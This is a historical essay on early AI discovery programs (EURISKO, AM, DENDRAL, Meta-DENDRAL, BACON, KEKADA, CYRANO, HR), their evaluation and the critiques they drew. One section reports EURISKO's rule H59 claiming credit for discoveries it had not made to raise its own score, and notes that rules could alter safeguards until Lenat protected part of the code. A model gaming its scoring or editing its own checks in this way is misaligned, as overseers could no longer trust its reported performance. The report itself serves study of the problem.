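To generalize a test, EURISKO would delete one or more of the conditions joined by AND, which often caused errors. Lisp checks such conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails, so a programmer can check that x is a list before looking at its first element. Without the first check, the second may cause an error. EURISKO arrived at a heuristic that recommended deleting conditions only from an AND whose conditions could run at the same time, not from one whose conditions had to run in sequence.

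This is one of the most impressive heuristics in the paper because it identifies why some deletions fail, whereas the two rules that survived from the H12 episode only forbid a kind of edit. However, Lenat does not explain how EURISKO came to distinguish between kinds of AND, or how it could tell which kind it was dealing with.

EURISKO succeeded in programming only when it modified functions that Lenat had divided among the slots of a unit, which fits his theory of representation match. But EURISKO also had the most information about those functions, so the division into small pieces may not fully explain its success.

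### Changes to the control loop

Lenat blamed the bugs in the control loop on an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Such bugs are harder to recover from than a bad heuristic, because the program uses the loop to record that a rule has failed and to lower the rule's worth. A fault in the loop may prevent it from doing either.

EURISKO could safely adjust its control in more limited ways. For each task, it chose a method of running rules, and it occasionally put together a new one. In one run, it also split the agenda for games into one part for the Traveller war game and one for all other games, then merged them days later when it had run out of things to try in Traveller. A poor decision of this kind would waste time but leave the basic loop of selecting, carrying out and reviewing work intact.

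### Two failures of evaluation

Each unit in EURISKO recorded its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but Johnson writes that it was more and more often a heuristic as the program worked on fleet design. The records gave EURISKO a simple way to assign credit for a success, because it could raise the worth of whichever rules were listed as discoverers. Working out each rule's real contribution would have been difficult, since many rules may play a part in one discovery.

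One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. The researchers were excited but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, Lenat found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture with a high worth appeared. In Johnson's version, it put its name in the creator slots of the concepts with the highest worth. In both versions, H59 did nothing useful and was credited with discoveries it had not made.

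H59 could do this without any understanding of the scoring system. Any rule could write in the record of discoverers, and a rule's worth depended on that record, so a variation that happened to write its own name there would gain worth. Other things being equal, EURISKO preferred rules with a higher worth, so the rule would then run more often and receive still more credit. This is an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

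Lenat found this type of behavior particularly hard to prevent because rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This was a retreat from the idea that EURISKO should be able to change every part of itself.

Lenat does not describe what the protected code contained or how well it worked. Such protection can stop a rule from removing a check, but a rule may still gain undeserved worth in a way the check does not cover. H59 was among the best rules by the program's own measure, and the researchers discovered the problem because they looked at what the rule did.

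Another heuristic, which arose from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to pick it as one of the first to remove, which solved the problem. If EURISKO had left it until last, it could have lost every heuristic it had made.

The heuristic was mostly right as a generalization, since nearly all the heuristics produced by applying a rule to itself had been useless. The mistake was to judge a rule by its origin and ignore its record. Protecting the code would not obviously have prevented this, because the program routinely removed bad heuristics.

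Johnson mentions a third kind of fault, a heuristic that did little except trigger itself repeatedly. EURISKO's timing records could often reveal such loops, but not the fault in H59, which looked like a success.

### Why the program stopped finding useful rules

A program that makes heuristics needs other heuristics to guide it, and these can become inadequate, as AM's did. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown claimed only "some successes" in getting a program to learn heuristics.

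Lenat later put less emphasis on representation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) instead blamed the small amount of knowledge AM and EURISKO had started with. They thought both programs probably had enough methods. Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit and had hoped it would be the need for new representations, but he now believed a program needed much of the everyday knowledge that people share.

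Lenat and Feigenbaum reasoned that people and programs learn new things by relating them to what they already know. A program that knows very little has few connections to make and no good way to judge whether a new generalization will be useful. They compared the two programs to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the nearest trees to spread. They also sketched a curve in which the rate of discovery rises with the amount already known, and placed every program written up to then on the flat part at the beginning.

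One earlier result supports them. EURISKO tried to infer its users' interests and habits. If a new user pressed a certain key combination during startup, it inferred that the person was impatient, knew other computer systems and was probably a scientist. Lenat reported in 1983 that EURISKO learned only very simple models of users, which did not surprise him because the program had no deep knowledge of how people use computers.

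The theory has more difficulty explaining why a program should slow down. According to the curve, EURISKO should have learned slowly at first and a little faster with every concept it added. Its slowdown would mean that its own discoveries were less useful for further learning than the knowledge people had given it. That may be true, and the campfire comparison suggests something similar, but the curve alone doesn't predict it.

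The published numbers do not show a slowdown either. Lenat compared early concepts with later ones for AM, but for EURISKO he gave only totals, such as the 11 heuristics from the mathematics run. A reader cannot tell whether those 11 all appeared early or arrived steadily over the 500 hours.

EURISKO showed some indirect signs of saturation. The Traveller agenda shrank because the program had run out of things to try. Lenat also noticed that its new concepts were very often equivalent to ones it already had. He added a quick check for duplicates that compared the concepts' defining slots and, for some functions, ran both versions on the same inputs to see if the results agreed. But he did not report how common duplicates were or whether they became more common over time.

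The available figures are hard to reconcile. Lenat reported that EURISKO found about seven heuristics for each new kind of slot, but in the mathematics run the ratio was 11 to 7. He believed mathematics was a poor field for new heuristics, which may explain the lower ratio. In 1987 he put EURISKO's total running time at several thousand processor hours, but his 1983 figures imply more than 10,000 hours for chip design alone.

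The amount of knowledge Lenat supplied in a field also did not predict how well EURISKO did there. The mathematics run started with about 200 mathematical concepts and produced no powerful rules about mathematics, while fleet design started with 146 new units and produced several useful rules about fleets. This comparison is only suggestive, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had broad everyday knowledge in mind, and because Lenat regularly removed bad rules and rewarded good ones during the fleet runs. A proper test would have given the same heuristics different amounts of general knowledge and counted the useful rules they produced without such help, but the papers on EURISKO report no such experiment.

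## Discovery programs that worked from experimental data

EURISKO kept its own scores, so a rule such as H59 could inflate its own worth. Other discovery programs of the period worked from laboratory measurements, which no rule inside the program could alter. DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL dealt with molecular structure, BACON looked for numerical laws, and KEKADA planned experiments in biochemistry.

### DENDRAL: from a spectrum to a molecule

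The DENDRAL project began at Stanford in 1965, ten years before Lenat wrote AM. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, trace it to two interests. Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem for studying how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had an algorithm that listed every way of connecting a given set of atoms, and hoped to identify unfamiliar compounds on Mars.

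Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined. A mass spectrometer helps by bombarding a sample with electrons, which break the molecules into fragments. It then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum is a series of peaks showing how common each mass was. DENDRAL's task was to infer the molecule's structure from these peaks.

Take 3-octanone, which has eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen. These atoms can form 698 chemically plausible structures. DENDRAL reduced them in three stages:

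1. **Plan.** The program looks in the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms. 3-octanone is a ketone, meaning that it has a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen with a carbon chain on either side. Ketones tend to break next to this C=O group, on one side or the other. Both of the resulting fragments contain the group, which has a mass of 28, so their masses add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. Here the molecule has a mass of 128 and the peaks are at 57 and 99. Such a pair is evidence of a ketone, and the two masses show how long the chains are.
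2. **Generate.** The program lists every structure that contains the groups on one list, called GOODLIST, and none of those on another, called BADLIST. For 3-octanone, four structures remained.
3. **Test.** The program predicts a spectrum for each remaining structure and ranks the structures by how well the predictions match the measured spectrum. The correct structure came first.

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) reports results for 12 ketones. Planning left at most seven candidate structures for each. The ranking put the correct structure first in ten cases and tied for first in the other two.

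Chemists supplied the rules. BADLIST began with about twenty arrangements of atoms too unstable to exist in ordinary molecules, such as three oxygen atoms in a row. For the amino acid threonine, these rules cut 1,758 possible structures to 238, and a simple theory of fragmentation cut those to two. For leucine, the same rules left 288 structures, and the correct one only tied for second place. For an amine with twenty carbon atoms, the mass spectrum cut 14.7 million plausible structures to 1.3 million. The number of methyl groups in the molecule, found with another laboratory technique, was enough to reduce these to one.

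The simple theory assumed that every bond in a molecule breaks, one at a time. This is nearly true of amino acids but not of ketones, so the chemist Carl Djerassi suggested ketones as the next test. Experts from his laboratory then spent months putting their knowledge of fragmentation into words. The researchers also tried several formulas for ranking candidates and found that simple ones did about as well as complex ones. The quality of the rules that predicted the spectra mattered much more. Similarly, the exact formula for a task's priority hardly affected what Lenat's program AM found.

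Mathematicians had proved that DENDRAL's generating algorithm would list every possible structure exactly once, so a chemist could be sure that a missing structure had broken a stated rule. Lindsay and colleagues contrast this with AM and EURISKO, whose rules proposed plausible candidates without defining the whole search space. No one could say which candidates those two programs had missed. But a complete generator requires someone to define the space in advance, which is possible for arrangements of atoms and much harder for "interesting concepts".

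The DENDRAL researchers also tried improving a candidate molecule step by step, with the program adjusting it to reduce the difference between the candidate's predicted spectrum and the real one. They found no adjustments that worked reliably, because a very small change in a molecule can cause a very large change in its spectrum. Lenat's assumption of continuity clearly fails here. DENDRAL therefore had to list whole structures and eliminate candidates, since it couldn't improve them by small changes as EURISKO could with a fleet.

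DENDRAL had limited success as a tool. It performed about as well as a non-expert chemist on the kinds of compound it had rules for, and few laboratories adopted the whole system. A chemist could probably have solved the problem unaided when DENDRAL returned only a few candidates, and a list of a thousand left the problem unsolved. In an informal check of about a dozen published papers, DENDRAL often found other structures that fitted the printed evidence, but further experiments showed that the chemists' answers were correct in all but one case. The chemists may have used knowledge they had not written down, a difficulty Lenat also described in interviewing experts.

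### Meta-DENDRAL: finding the chemists' rules

A chemist took one or two weeks to write rules for a new class of simple compounds, and could take one or two months for a complex class. Meta-DENDRAL was an attempt to derive the rules from data instead. In *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg present it as a first step from using a scientific theory to forming one.

The program received molecules of known structure together with their spectra. Its first part, INTSUM, worked out which breaks could have produced each peak. It considered only breaks within certain limits, such as no broken double bonds and no more than two hydrogen atoms moving between fragments. A second part, RULEGEN, then looked for features the breaking bonds shared. It started with a general rule, in effect "any bond breaks", and added details about the neighboring atoms as long as the more specific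 rule fitted the evidence better.

RULEGEN did little checking for peaks that a rule predicted but the spectrometer had not found. A third part, RULEMOD, checked for these errors. It made a rule more specific if this removed wrong predictions, made it more general if this added none, and merged or deleted rules that explained the same peaks. Leaving most of this checking to RULEMOD saved time, since checking every early candidate would have been slow.

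The table below lists the main published results. The "ion current" is the total signal from all charged fragments, so a rule that explains a large peak counts for more than one that explains a small peak. Androstanes are a family of steroids, and the names in the table indicate how many keto (C=O) groups each molecule has.

| Class of compound | Molecules studied | Rules found | Ion current explained |
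|---|---|---|---|
| Simple amines | 11 | 5 | 84% |
| Estrogens | 10 | 8 | Over 40% |
| Androstanes with two keto groups | 9 | 8 | 33% |
| Androstanes with three keto groups | 8 | 10 | 60% |

The amines and estrogens were tests, since chemists already knew all five amine rules and five of the eight estrogen rules. No one had published fragmentation rules for the androstane classes. Meta-DENDRAL found eight rules for androstanes with one keto group, and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published the androstane results in 1976. These results are better evidence of a discovery than AM's arithmetic, which people had known for centuries.

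The 33% figure is low partly because of INTSUM. Lindsay and colleagues report that the rules covered 77% of the data that INTSUM could explain, so the breaks INTSUM permitted accounted for only about 43% of the ion current. Meta-DENDRAL could not have written any rule to explain the rest.

The researchers then tested whether the rules could pick out the right molecule. The program predicted a spectrum for each of the 165 possible androstanes with three keto groups and compared the predictions with the measured spectra of eight compounds. The correct structure ranked between 3rd and 20th in all eight cases, and 5th or better in five of them. A random ranking would have put it at about 83rd on average. For androstanes with two keto groups, which have 55 possible structures, the correct one ranked first in three of nine cases and no lower than 16th in the others. The rules for one keto group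 did much worse, reliably identifying only two compounds, because they often predicted the same fragments for every molecule.

These rankings probably overstate how well the rules would work on new samples. The numbers of test compounds match the numbers of compounds from which Meta-DENDRAL derived its rules, so they were very likely the same compounds. A stronger test would have used spectra that were held back when the rules were derived.

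Meta-DENDRAL learned from labeled examples, the approach that later displaced hand-written heuristics. It could combine only the terms people had given it, such as atom types, bonds and hydrogen counts. Buchanan and colleagues note that it did not invent new terms, whereas AM defined primes and then used them to define another concept.

### BACON: laws from tables of numbers

BACON needed much less knowledge of its subject. Pat Langley wrote the first version at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978 and developed later ones with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. The program received a table of measurements and looked for a combination of the columns that stayed constant. Its main heuristics were:

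- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is always constant.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, consider their product.

These three rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table below gives distances in multiples of the Earth's distance and periods in years.

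| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet to within about 0.2%. The program then proposes that D³/P² is constant.

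BACON had few unproductive steps available. Multiplying P by D/P gives back D, and dividing D²/P by P gives the square of D/P, which does not help. The direction in which two columns change shows what to try next, like the clicks that guide Simon's burglar with the faulty safe. The method depends on the law having a suitable form. Its rules find products and ratios of powers but give no guidance if a quantity rises and then falls.

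BACON depends on accurate data. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow first illustrate its discovery of Kepler's third law with invented planets that fit the law exactly. They also gave BACON a seventeenth-century astronomer's figures for four moons of Jupiter. The law requires D³/P², the cube of a moon's distance divided by the square of its period, to be constant, but in these figures it ranges from about 51 to 58, and the innermost moon's value is 7% above the average. BACON accepts the law only if someone sets its tolerance wide enough, which also makes it easier to accept a false law. Lindsay and colleagues assumed that any measurement could be wrong, so DENDRAL weighed many peaks together rather than relying on one strict test.

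Later versions of BACON dealt with more than two variables by holding all but two fixed. For a gas at one temperature, pressure falls as volume rises, and their product is constant. When the experiment is repeated at other temperatures, the product rises with absolute temperature, so the program considers the ratio of the two. That ratio rises with the amount of gas, and dividing by that amount gives the ideal gas law. BACON could also define a property that no one had measured, such as the resistance of a wire, if a ratio was constant for each wire but differed between wires.

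The same few heuristics led to laws in astronomy, electricity and chemistry, so Langley and Simon had clearly not designed them for Kepler's work alone. But all of these laws were already in textbooks, and the researchers knew which tables contained a law and what a correct answer would look like.

### KEKADA: choosing the next experiment

BACON analyzed the measurements it received, while KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in *The Processes of Scientific Discovery* (1988), also selected which experiments to do. They modeled it on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1931–32 how the liver makes urea. The historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed Krebs's work almost day by day from laboratory notebooks and interviews, so Kulkarni and Simon had an unusually detailed record to compare with the program's behavior.

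KEKADA had heuristics for choosing a problem, proposing hypotheses, designing an experiment and predicting its result. If the result was outside the expected range, the program treated the surprise as a new problem. It then tried to find out how widely the effect occurred, whether related substances also caused it, and which part of the process was responsible.

Krebs found that liver tissue given ammonia and the amino acid ornithine together produced far more urea than he had expected. KEKADA reached the same result, focused on it, and then concluded that ornithine is a catalyst that helps turn ammonia into urea without being used up. Its sequence of experiments was broadly similar to the one in Holmes's account.

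KEKADA is good evidence that a program can use surprise to decide what to study. AM's interestingness rules also guided what it studied, but they responded to patterns in concepts AM had defined itself, while KEKADA responded to differences between its expectations and laboratory results. KEKADA's resemblance to Krebs is weaker evidence, because Kulkarni and Simon had read the history before they wrote the heuristics. KEKADA also had no laboratory and relied on people to supply results, so it could follow a new line of research only as far as someone could tell it what would have happened.

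### Who had done the hard part?

The best-known criticism of BACON came from David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that BACON received exactly the two variables it needed, in a table with nothing irrelevant. Kepler had to work out which quantities were worth comparing, and he spent years on other ideas, including a scheme that fitted the planets' orbits around nested geometric solids. In their view, people had used hindsight to do most of the discovering before the program started. They thought the problem was general, because deciding how to represent a situation is inseparable from reasoning about it.

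Simon, Langley and their colleagues had already limited their claim in the 1987 book. They treated science as a set of tasks, including finding problems, designing instruments, gathering data and finding laws, and offered BACON as a model of finding laws. Other programs could take on other tasks, as KEKADA did with experiments. Scientists also often inherit their data and variables. Kepler relied on Tycho Brahe's observations, and astronomers had long known the planets' periods.

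In an experiment published in 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law. The search was hard enough that most people failed, which supports Simon's view that BACON modeled a real part of the work. But four people without Kepler's training succeeded in a short session once they had the right two columns, which suggests that preparing the table was a large part of Kepler's achievement.

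BACON's successes show that a few simple heuristics can find a law in well-chosen data, but they provide little evidence about whether a program could choose the data. The objection is right on that point. Scientists separate the two tasks whenever one person analyzes another's measurements, so the stronger claim that they cannot be separated is harder to accept. In *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), Langley emphasized how much developers contribute by framing the problem, preparing the data and selecting the output.

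This criticism applies less to DENDRAL because it worked on spectra from real samples, which contained errors and irrelevant peaks. But people still supplied its representation of molecules as atoms joined by bonds. Lenat gave AM similar help by choosing bags as a starting concept.

### Goals, judges and rules

The programs can be compared with AM and EURISKO on who set the goal, how the results were judged, and whether the program changed its own rules.

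| Program | Source of the goal | Judge of success | Changes to its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | A chemist with an unknown compound | The measured spectrum | None; people or Meta-DENDRAL supply new rules |
| Meta-DENDRAL | Researchers who choose a class of compounds | Known molecules and their spectra | None; it writes rules for DENDRAL |
| BACON | Researchers who choose the table | Whether a quantity stays constant | None |
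| KEKADA | Researchers at first, then surprises | Experimental results that people supply | None to its heuristics; its hypotheses change |
| AM | The program, within fields Lenat chose | Its interestingness rules, then Lenat | Almost none |
| EURISKO | The user picks a field, the program picks tasks | Its worth ratings, simulators, Lenat and two tournaments | Many |

The programs whose results could be tested most reliably had the least freedom. A chemist can check a structure against a spectrum because the question was precise from the start. No measurement could have shown whether AM should study numbers with two divisors or numbers with three. EURISKO's fleets are the main exception, since the program had wide freedom in designing them and the tournament still gave a clear result. But the tournament tested only the fleets, and there was no comparable test for EURISKO's new heuristics.

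Meta-DENDRAL is the closest parallel to EURISKO's work on heuristics, because both programs produced rules. A Meta-DENDRAL rule could not inflate its own score as H59 did, since the score depended on peaks in a spectrum. But because Meta-DENDRAL was separate from the rules it produced, a new rule about androstanes could improve DENDRAL's predictions but did not make Meta-DENDRAL better at finding the next rule.

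## Independent checks: critics, rebuilt programs and recovered source code

Other researchers checked the AM and EURISKO programs because no laboratory measurement could show whether AM's concepts or EURISKO's heuristics were any good. Two critics compared Lenat's description of AM with its reported results, and several groups built similar programs. Since late 2023, anyone has been able to read much of the original code.

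### The printed rules and the program

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, two British researchers, made the most detailed criticism of AM in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They used the program to illustrate a problem they saw throughout AI. McCarthy had complained about "look-ma-no-hands" research, in which someone writes a large program, prints one or two impressive outputs and publishes them. By the 1980s most researchers also stated the principles behind their programs. But Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that these principles may not match the code in detail. When the program succeeds, the principles look well supported, and nobody tests them in any other way.

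Lenat's thesis on AM described one short control loop and printed 242 heuristics in English. Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out how the heuristics would run on that loop and found places where the two did not fit. Lenat looked over the code again and drafted a reply in October 1982, agreeing with most of their detailed points.

Anyone rebuilding AM from its printed rules had to restore each rule's first condition, which Lenat had left out because it only repeated the heading. The thesis grouped the rules by concept and facet, and a later copy of the list, *AM's Heuristics* (1978), has separate headings for the examples, conjectures and analogies of any concept, among others. But a heading could be misleading, as with the rules for Coalesce, the operation that turns multiplication into squaring. Their heading was "Coalesce.Fillin", which suggests the condition "if the task is to fill in any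 facet of Coalesce". In the program, however, they were under "Coalesce.Examples.Fillin" and applied only when the task was to find examples of Coalesce, meaning new operations such as squaring. A rebuilt AM with the broader condition would also run these rules when the task was to find a generalization of Coalesce, and might record squaring as one.

Ritchie and Hanna guessed the right location. Lenat argued that the thesis could not have been too sloppy if they could work out the correct answer each time. This fairly defends the small errors, but a reader could not have been sure the guesses were right until Lenat confirmed them.

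Other rules had conditions about what had already happened, beginning with words such as "after trying to". A rule might, for instance, act when no other rule had found any examples. If AM went through its rules only once, this rule might run before the ones that look for examples, and its condition would then always be met. Lenat explained that AM ran the whole set of rules twice and kept a detailed trace of the task, so on the second pass the rule could check whether any other had succeeded.

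According to the thesis, AM found relevant rules by following links between concepts. But Lenat explained in his reply that the program kept the rules that proposed new tasks in one big list, and ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. He had moved these rules several times while developing AM.

Lenat often coded three or so related printed rules as one larger block. Counting each block as one rule, he estimated that AM had about 150 rules rather than 243, some of them very big. This makes it harder to test AM by removing one printed rule at a time, since a rule may share its code with others.

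The critics found some passages in Lenat's account of AM obscure. One printed rule, for example, applies to expressions that are "structurally similar" without saying what counts as similar. Lenat replied that these passages were central to how AM worked because they dealt with code synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He had begun AM as a thesis on that subject under Cordell Green, and he now called writing and testing tiny Lisp programs a fundamental source of AM's power. The thesis had described some of this code as a "hack", but he said the word referred to knowledge about writing Interlisp programs and never to mathematics.

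If that is right, AM had no hidden shortcuts to particular theorems. But the answer is also a concession to the critics on their main point. The thesis presented the heuristics as the source of AM's power, yet the code that turned them into working Lisp was just as important. Readers could not see that code, so they could study all 242 rules without learning how much AM depended on it.

Lenat and Brown's published reply appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, directly after the criticism. It turned to the broader question of why short Lisp programs so often express mathematical ideas, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program discovers. *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a post on the blog Paraprogramming Dispatches, blames the thesis's informal pseudocode for several of the critics' misunderstandings. Lenat's draft partly supports this,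 since he thought they had misread what he meant by blending rules together. But he also strongly agreed with their call for better reporting, and wished only that they had chosen another program to dissect.

### CYRANO and the idea of closure

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rebuilt the programs in the mid-1980s. Haase (1986) reports in *Discovery Systems* that a first version of CYRANO, which copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation, duplicated "about half of AM's reported performance". This is the best published evidence that the general method could produce such results for someone other than Lenat. It is not fully independent, because Haase had talked with Lenat and spent some hours using EURISKO at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Haase also doesn't list the results CYRANO reproduced.

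If CYRANO ended with the same concepts as AM, that would not show that it reached them in the same way, and accounts of AM's own route differ. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a second paper with the same main title, says AM discovered primes by starting from factorizations that happen to be pairs. In the excerpt Lenat printed, AM counted divisors and picked out numbers with exactly two. Haase also traces Goldbach's conjecture to adding primes, while in Lenat's excerpt AM ran addition backwards. AM may have taken different routes in different runs, or Haase may have filled gaps in the published accounts.

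Work on CYRANO led Haase to a condition he called closure, which requires that a program be able to use the concepts it creates to create further ones. His main example is Canonize, the operation that took AM from "same size" to numbers. AM used Canonize only once, and Haase argued that the way the operation worked made a second use impossible.

Canonize could recognize only a few kinds of difference between objects, such as a changed, added, deleted or reordered element. This was enough for lists of the same size, because replacing every element with T made two such lists equal.

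Suppose AM had applied Canonize to numbers and tried to group those that leave the same remainder when divided by 3. It should put 1, 4 and 7 together, and 2, 5 and 8 together. In AM, a number was a bag of T's. Replacing its elements with T changes nothing because they are all T already, and reordering them changes nothing because a bag has no order. Ignoring added or deleted elements would put every number in the same group. None of the differences Canonize could recognize gives the right groups, so Canonize could not work on the numbers it had produced.

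Haase's second objection was that Canonize used the fact that "same size" divides lists into groups but never recorded the groups as concepts. It produced one standard bag for each group, and it was Lenat who connected these bags with the idea of number by naming them "Numbers". This bears on Lenat and Brown's question about where the meaning lies.

CYRANO instead made each group a concept, such as the class of all lists with five elements. It could then carry operations over from the lists to the groups. For example, joining any list of two elements to any list of three gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. Because the groups were ordinary concepts, CYRANO could in principle group them again. Haase hoped it would go on to remainders, fractions and vectors.

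These were predictions, however, and in 1987 Haase wrote that CYRANO had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among possible groupings. Any program that meets the condition can combine each new concept with all the others, so the number of candidates becomes a serious problem. Closure allows the program to continue but does not help it decide which concepts are worth keeping.

Closure also only partly explains AM's decline. AM got from numbers to primes mostly with rules that did meet the closure condition. For example, it could restrict an operation to a narrower class of inputs, then restrict the result again. The failure of Canonize explains why AM never made another jump as large as the one from lists to numbers, but not why the program spent its last tasks on useless compositions.

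### Brute force and competing explanations

Haase thought AM's search for operations was less impressive than its choice of concepts. By his count, multiplication was one step from AM's starting point and the operation that finds divisors was only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Weimin Shen tried something close to this at Carnegie Mellon and described it in *Functional Transformations in AI Discovery Systems* (1987).

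Tom Dietterich (1987), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, reports in *Lenat's AM program*, a post to an AI mailing list, that Shen designed a set of operators and applied them by brute force. This produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and iterated exponentiation, in which a number is repeatedly raised to its own power.

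Three operators are enough to connect everything on this list. One repeats an operation, another gives it the same number for both inputs, and the third runs it backwards:

| Operation | Repeated | Same number twice | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Multiplication | Doubling | Subtraction |
| Multiplication | Exponentiation | Squaring | Division |
| Exponentiation | Iterated exponentiation | x to the power x | Logarithm |

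Reversing doubling and squaring gives halving and square roots. Mathematicians have names for nearly all the resulting operations, so a program with these operators hardly needs rules of interestingness to find familiar arithmetic. AM had the second and third operators, named Coalesce and Invert, and could also repeat an operation.

Iterated exponentiation goes further than AM did in this direction. But Shen's list contains only operations, with no primes, unique factorization or conjectures. It also does not show whether the program could have picked out the important operations if people had not already known them. Dietterich does not report how many useless operations the program produced. That number matters because finding eleven good operations among twenty candidates by brute force is very different from finding them among a million.

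Dietterich used Shen's results to support a new hypothesis about why AM had worked, which was that its operators produced a space "dense in interesting mathematical concepts", so almost any search would have found some. He complained that Lenat had already given three explanations, first crediting the heuristics, then the match between Lisp and mathematics, and finally the amount of everyday knowledge a program has. No one had properly tested any of the three, so more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not know why it had worked.

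The explanations, including Haase's, make different predictions:

| Source of AM's success or failure | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|
| Heuristics | Without them, the cost of finding good concepts grows exponentially as the search gets deeper |
| Match between Lisp and mathematics | The same operators find far fewer good concepts in a less suitable notation |
| General knowledge | A program with more of it keeps finding good concepts for longer |
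| Closure | A more general Canonize takes AM further |
| Dense operators | Brute force costs only polynomially more; notation and general knowledge hardly matter |

Suppose a guided search needs 300 candidates to find a concept. If brute force needs the square of that number, which is polynomial growth, it must test 90,000 candidates, which would have been hard in 1976 and is trivial now. But if the number grows exponentially, each further step multiplies it again, and brute force soon fails on any computer.

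An experiment could separate these explanations by starting several versions of AM from the same concepts and changing one thing at a time. Judges who did not know which version had produced each concept would count the good ones per thousand candidates at each depth. Dietterich wrote that he was already testing his hypothesis, but he does not seem to have published the result. Lenat's experiment with choosing tasks at random is relevant but does not separate the explanations, because he reported only a single slowdown, which does not show how the slowdown would grow with depth, and he left in place the heuristics that proposed the tasks.

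Dietterich's case against the Lisp explanation is weaker than it first appears. He points out that AM rarely edited the text of a definition, and that Shen's operators never did. But AM needed one of these rare edits to reach numbers, because it obtained "same size" by deleting a condition from the definition of equality. Shen's results show that a program can get from one arithmetic operation to another without such edits, but not that AM could have reached arithmetic without them.

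Others wrote their own versions of AM. Steven Tanimoto's textbook *The Elements of Artificial Intelligence Using Common Lisp* describes a simple one called Pythagoras. Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas at Austin wrote one in the logic programming language Prolog, and the code is available as *am-utexas*. Someone could use the Prolog version to test the Lisp explanation by giving it and a Lisp version the same operators and heuristics, then comparing how many good and bad concepts each produces.

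### HR and outside judges

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh developed a later discovery program at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s and named it HR, after the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Ramanujan. HR stored each concept as a table of examples. In the table for divisors, the rows for 9 would be (9, 1), (9, 3) and (9, 9). A small set of general operations, called production rules, turned one or two tables into a new one.

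HR could find primes from this table by counting the rows for each number and keeping the numbers with a count of two. It could also keep the numbers whose count is one of their divisors, which Colton called refactorable. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3, and 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6.

HR meets Haase's closure condition by design, because every production rule takes tables and produces a table. Its results are also further evidence that a discovery program can find mathematical concepts without editing the text of Lisp definitions. But HR could start number theory with concepts such as divisors, so it did not have to repeat AM's path from equality to numbers.

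Colton had better ways to check the results of his program, HR, than Lenat had for his own work. HR could look up a number sequence in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a public database that mathematicians use, and discard it if it was already there. The encyclopedia accepted more than a dozen of HR's sequences, including the refactorable numbers. Acceptance is a modest standard, but the editors were independent of Colton.

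It later turned out that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined refactorable numbers in 1990. The program had rediscovered a known concept that its author had not planned for it to find, as AM had done with numbers that Ramanujan had studied.

HR was also linked to programs that test conjectures. In algebra, the theorem prover Otter tried to prove each conjecture, and if it failed, the program MACE looked for a counterexample. HR could add any counterexample to its tables and avoid making the same mistake again. AM had no such check on its false conjecture about perfect squares.

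### The code in Stanford's archive

For about forty years, researchers had no public copy of AM or EURISKO to examine. Lenat kept EURISKO's code private, and in later decades he said he had no copy of either program. A programmer known online as White_Flame found both in November 2023, shortly after Lenat's death. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search began with a passage in the AM thesis that lists the program's files and tells readers which ones to take if they want to "steal AM". The name AM is almost impossible to search for, but searching for the file names led to SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's computer that Bruce Baumgart maintains. A password had protected Lenat's files there until his death.

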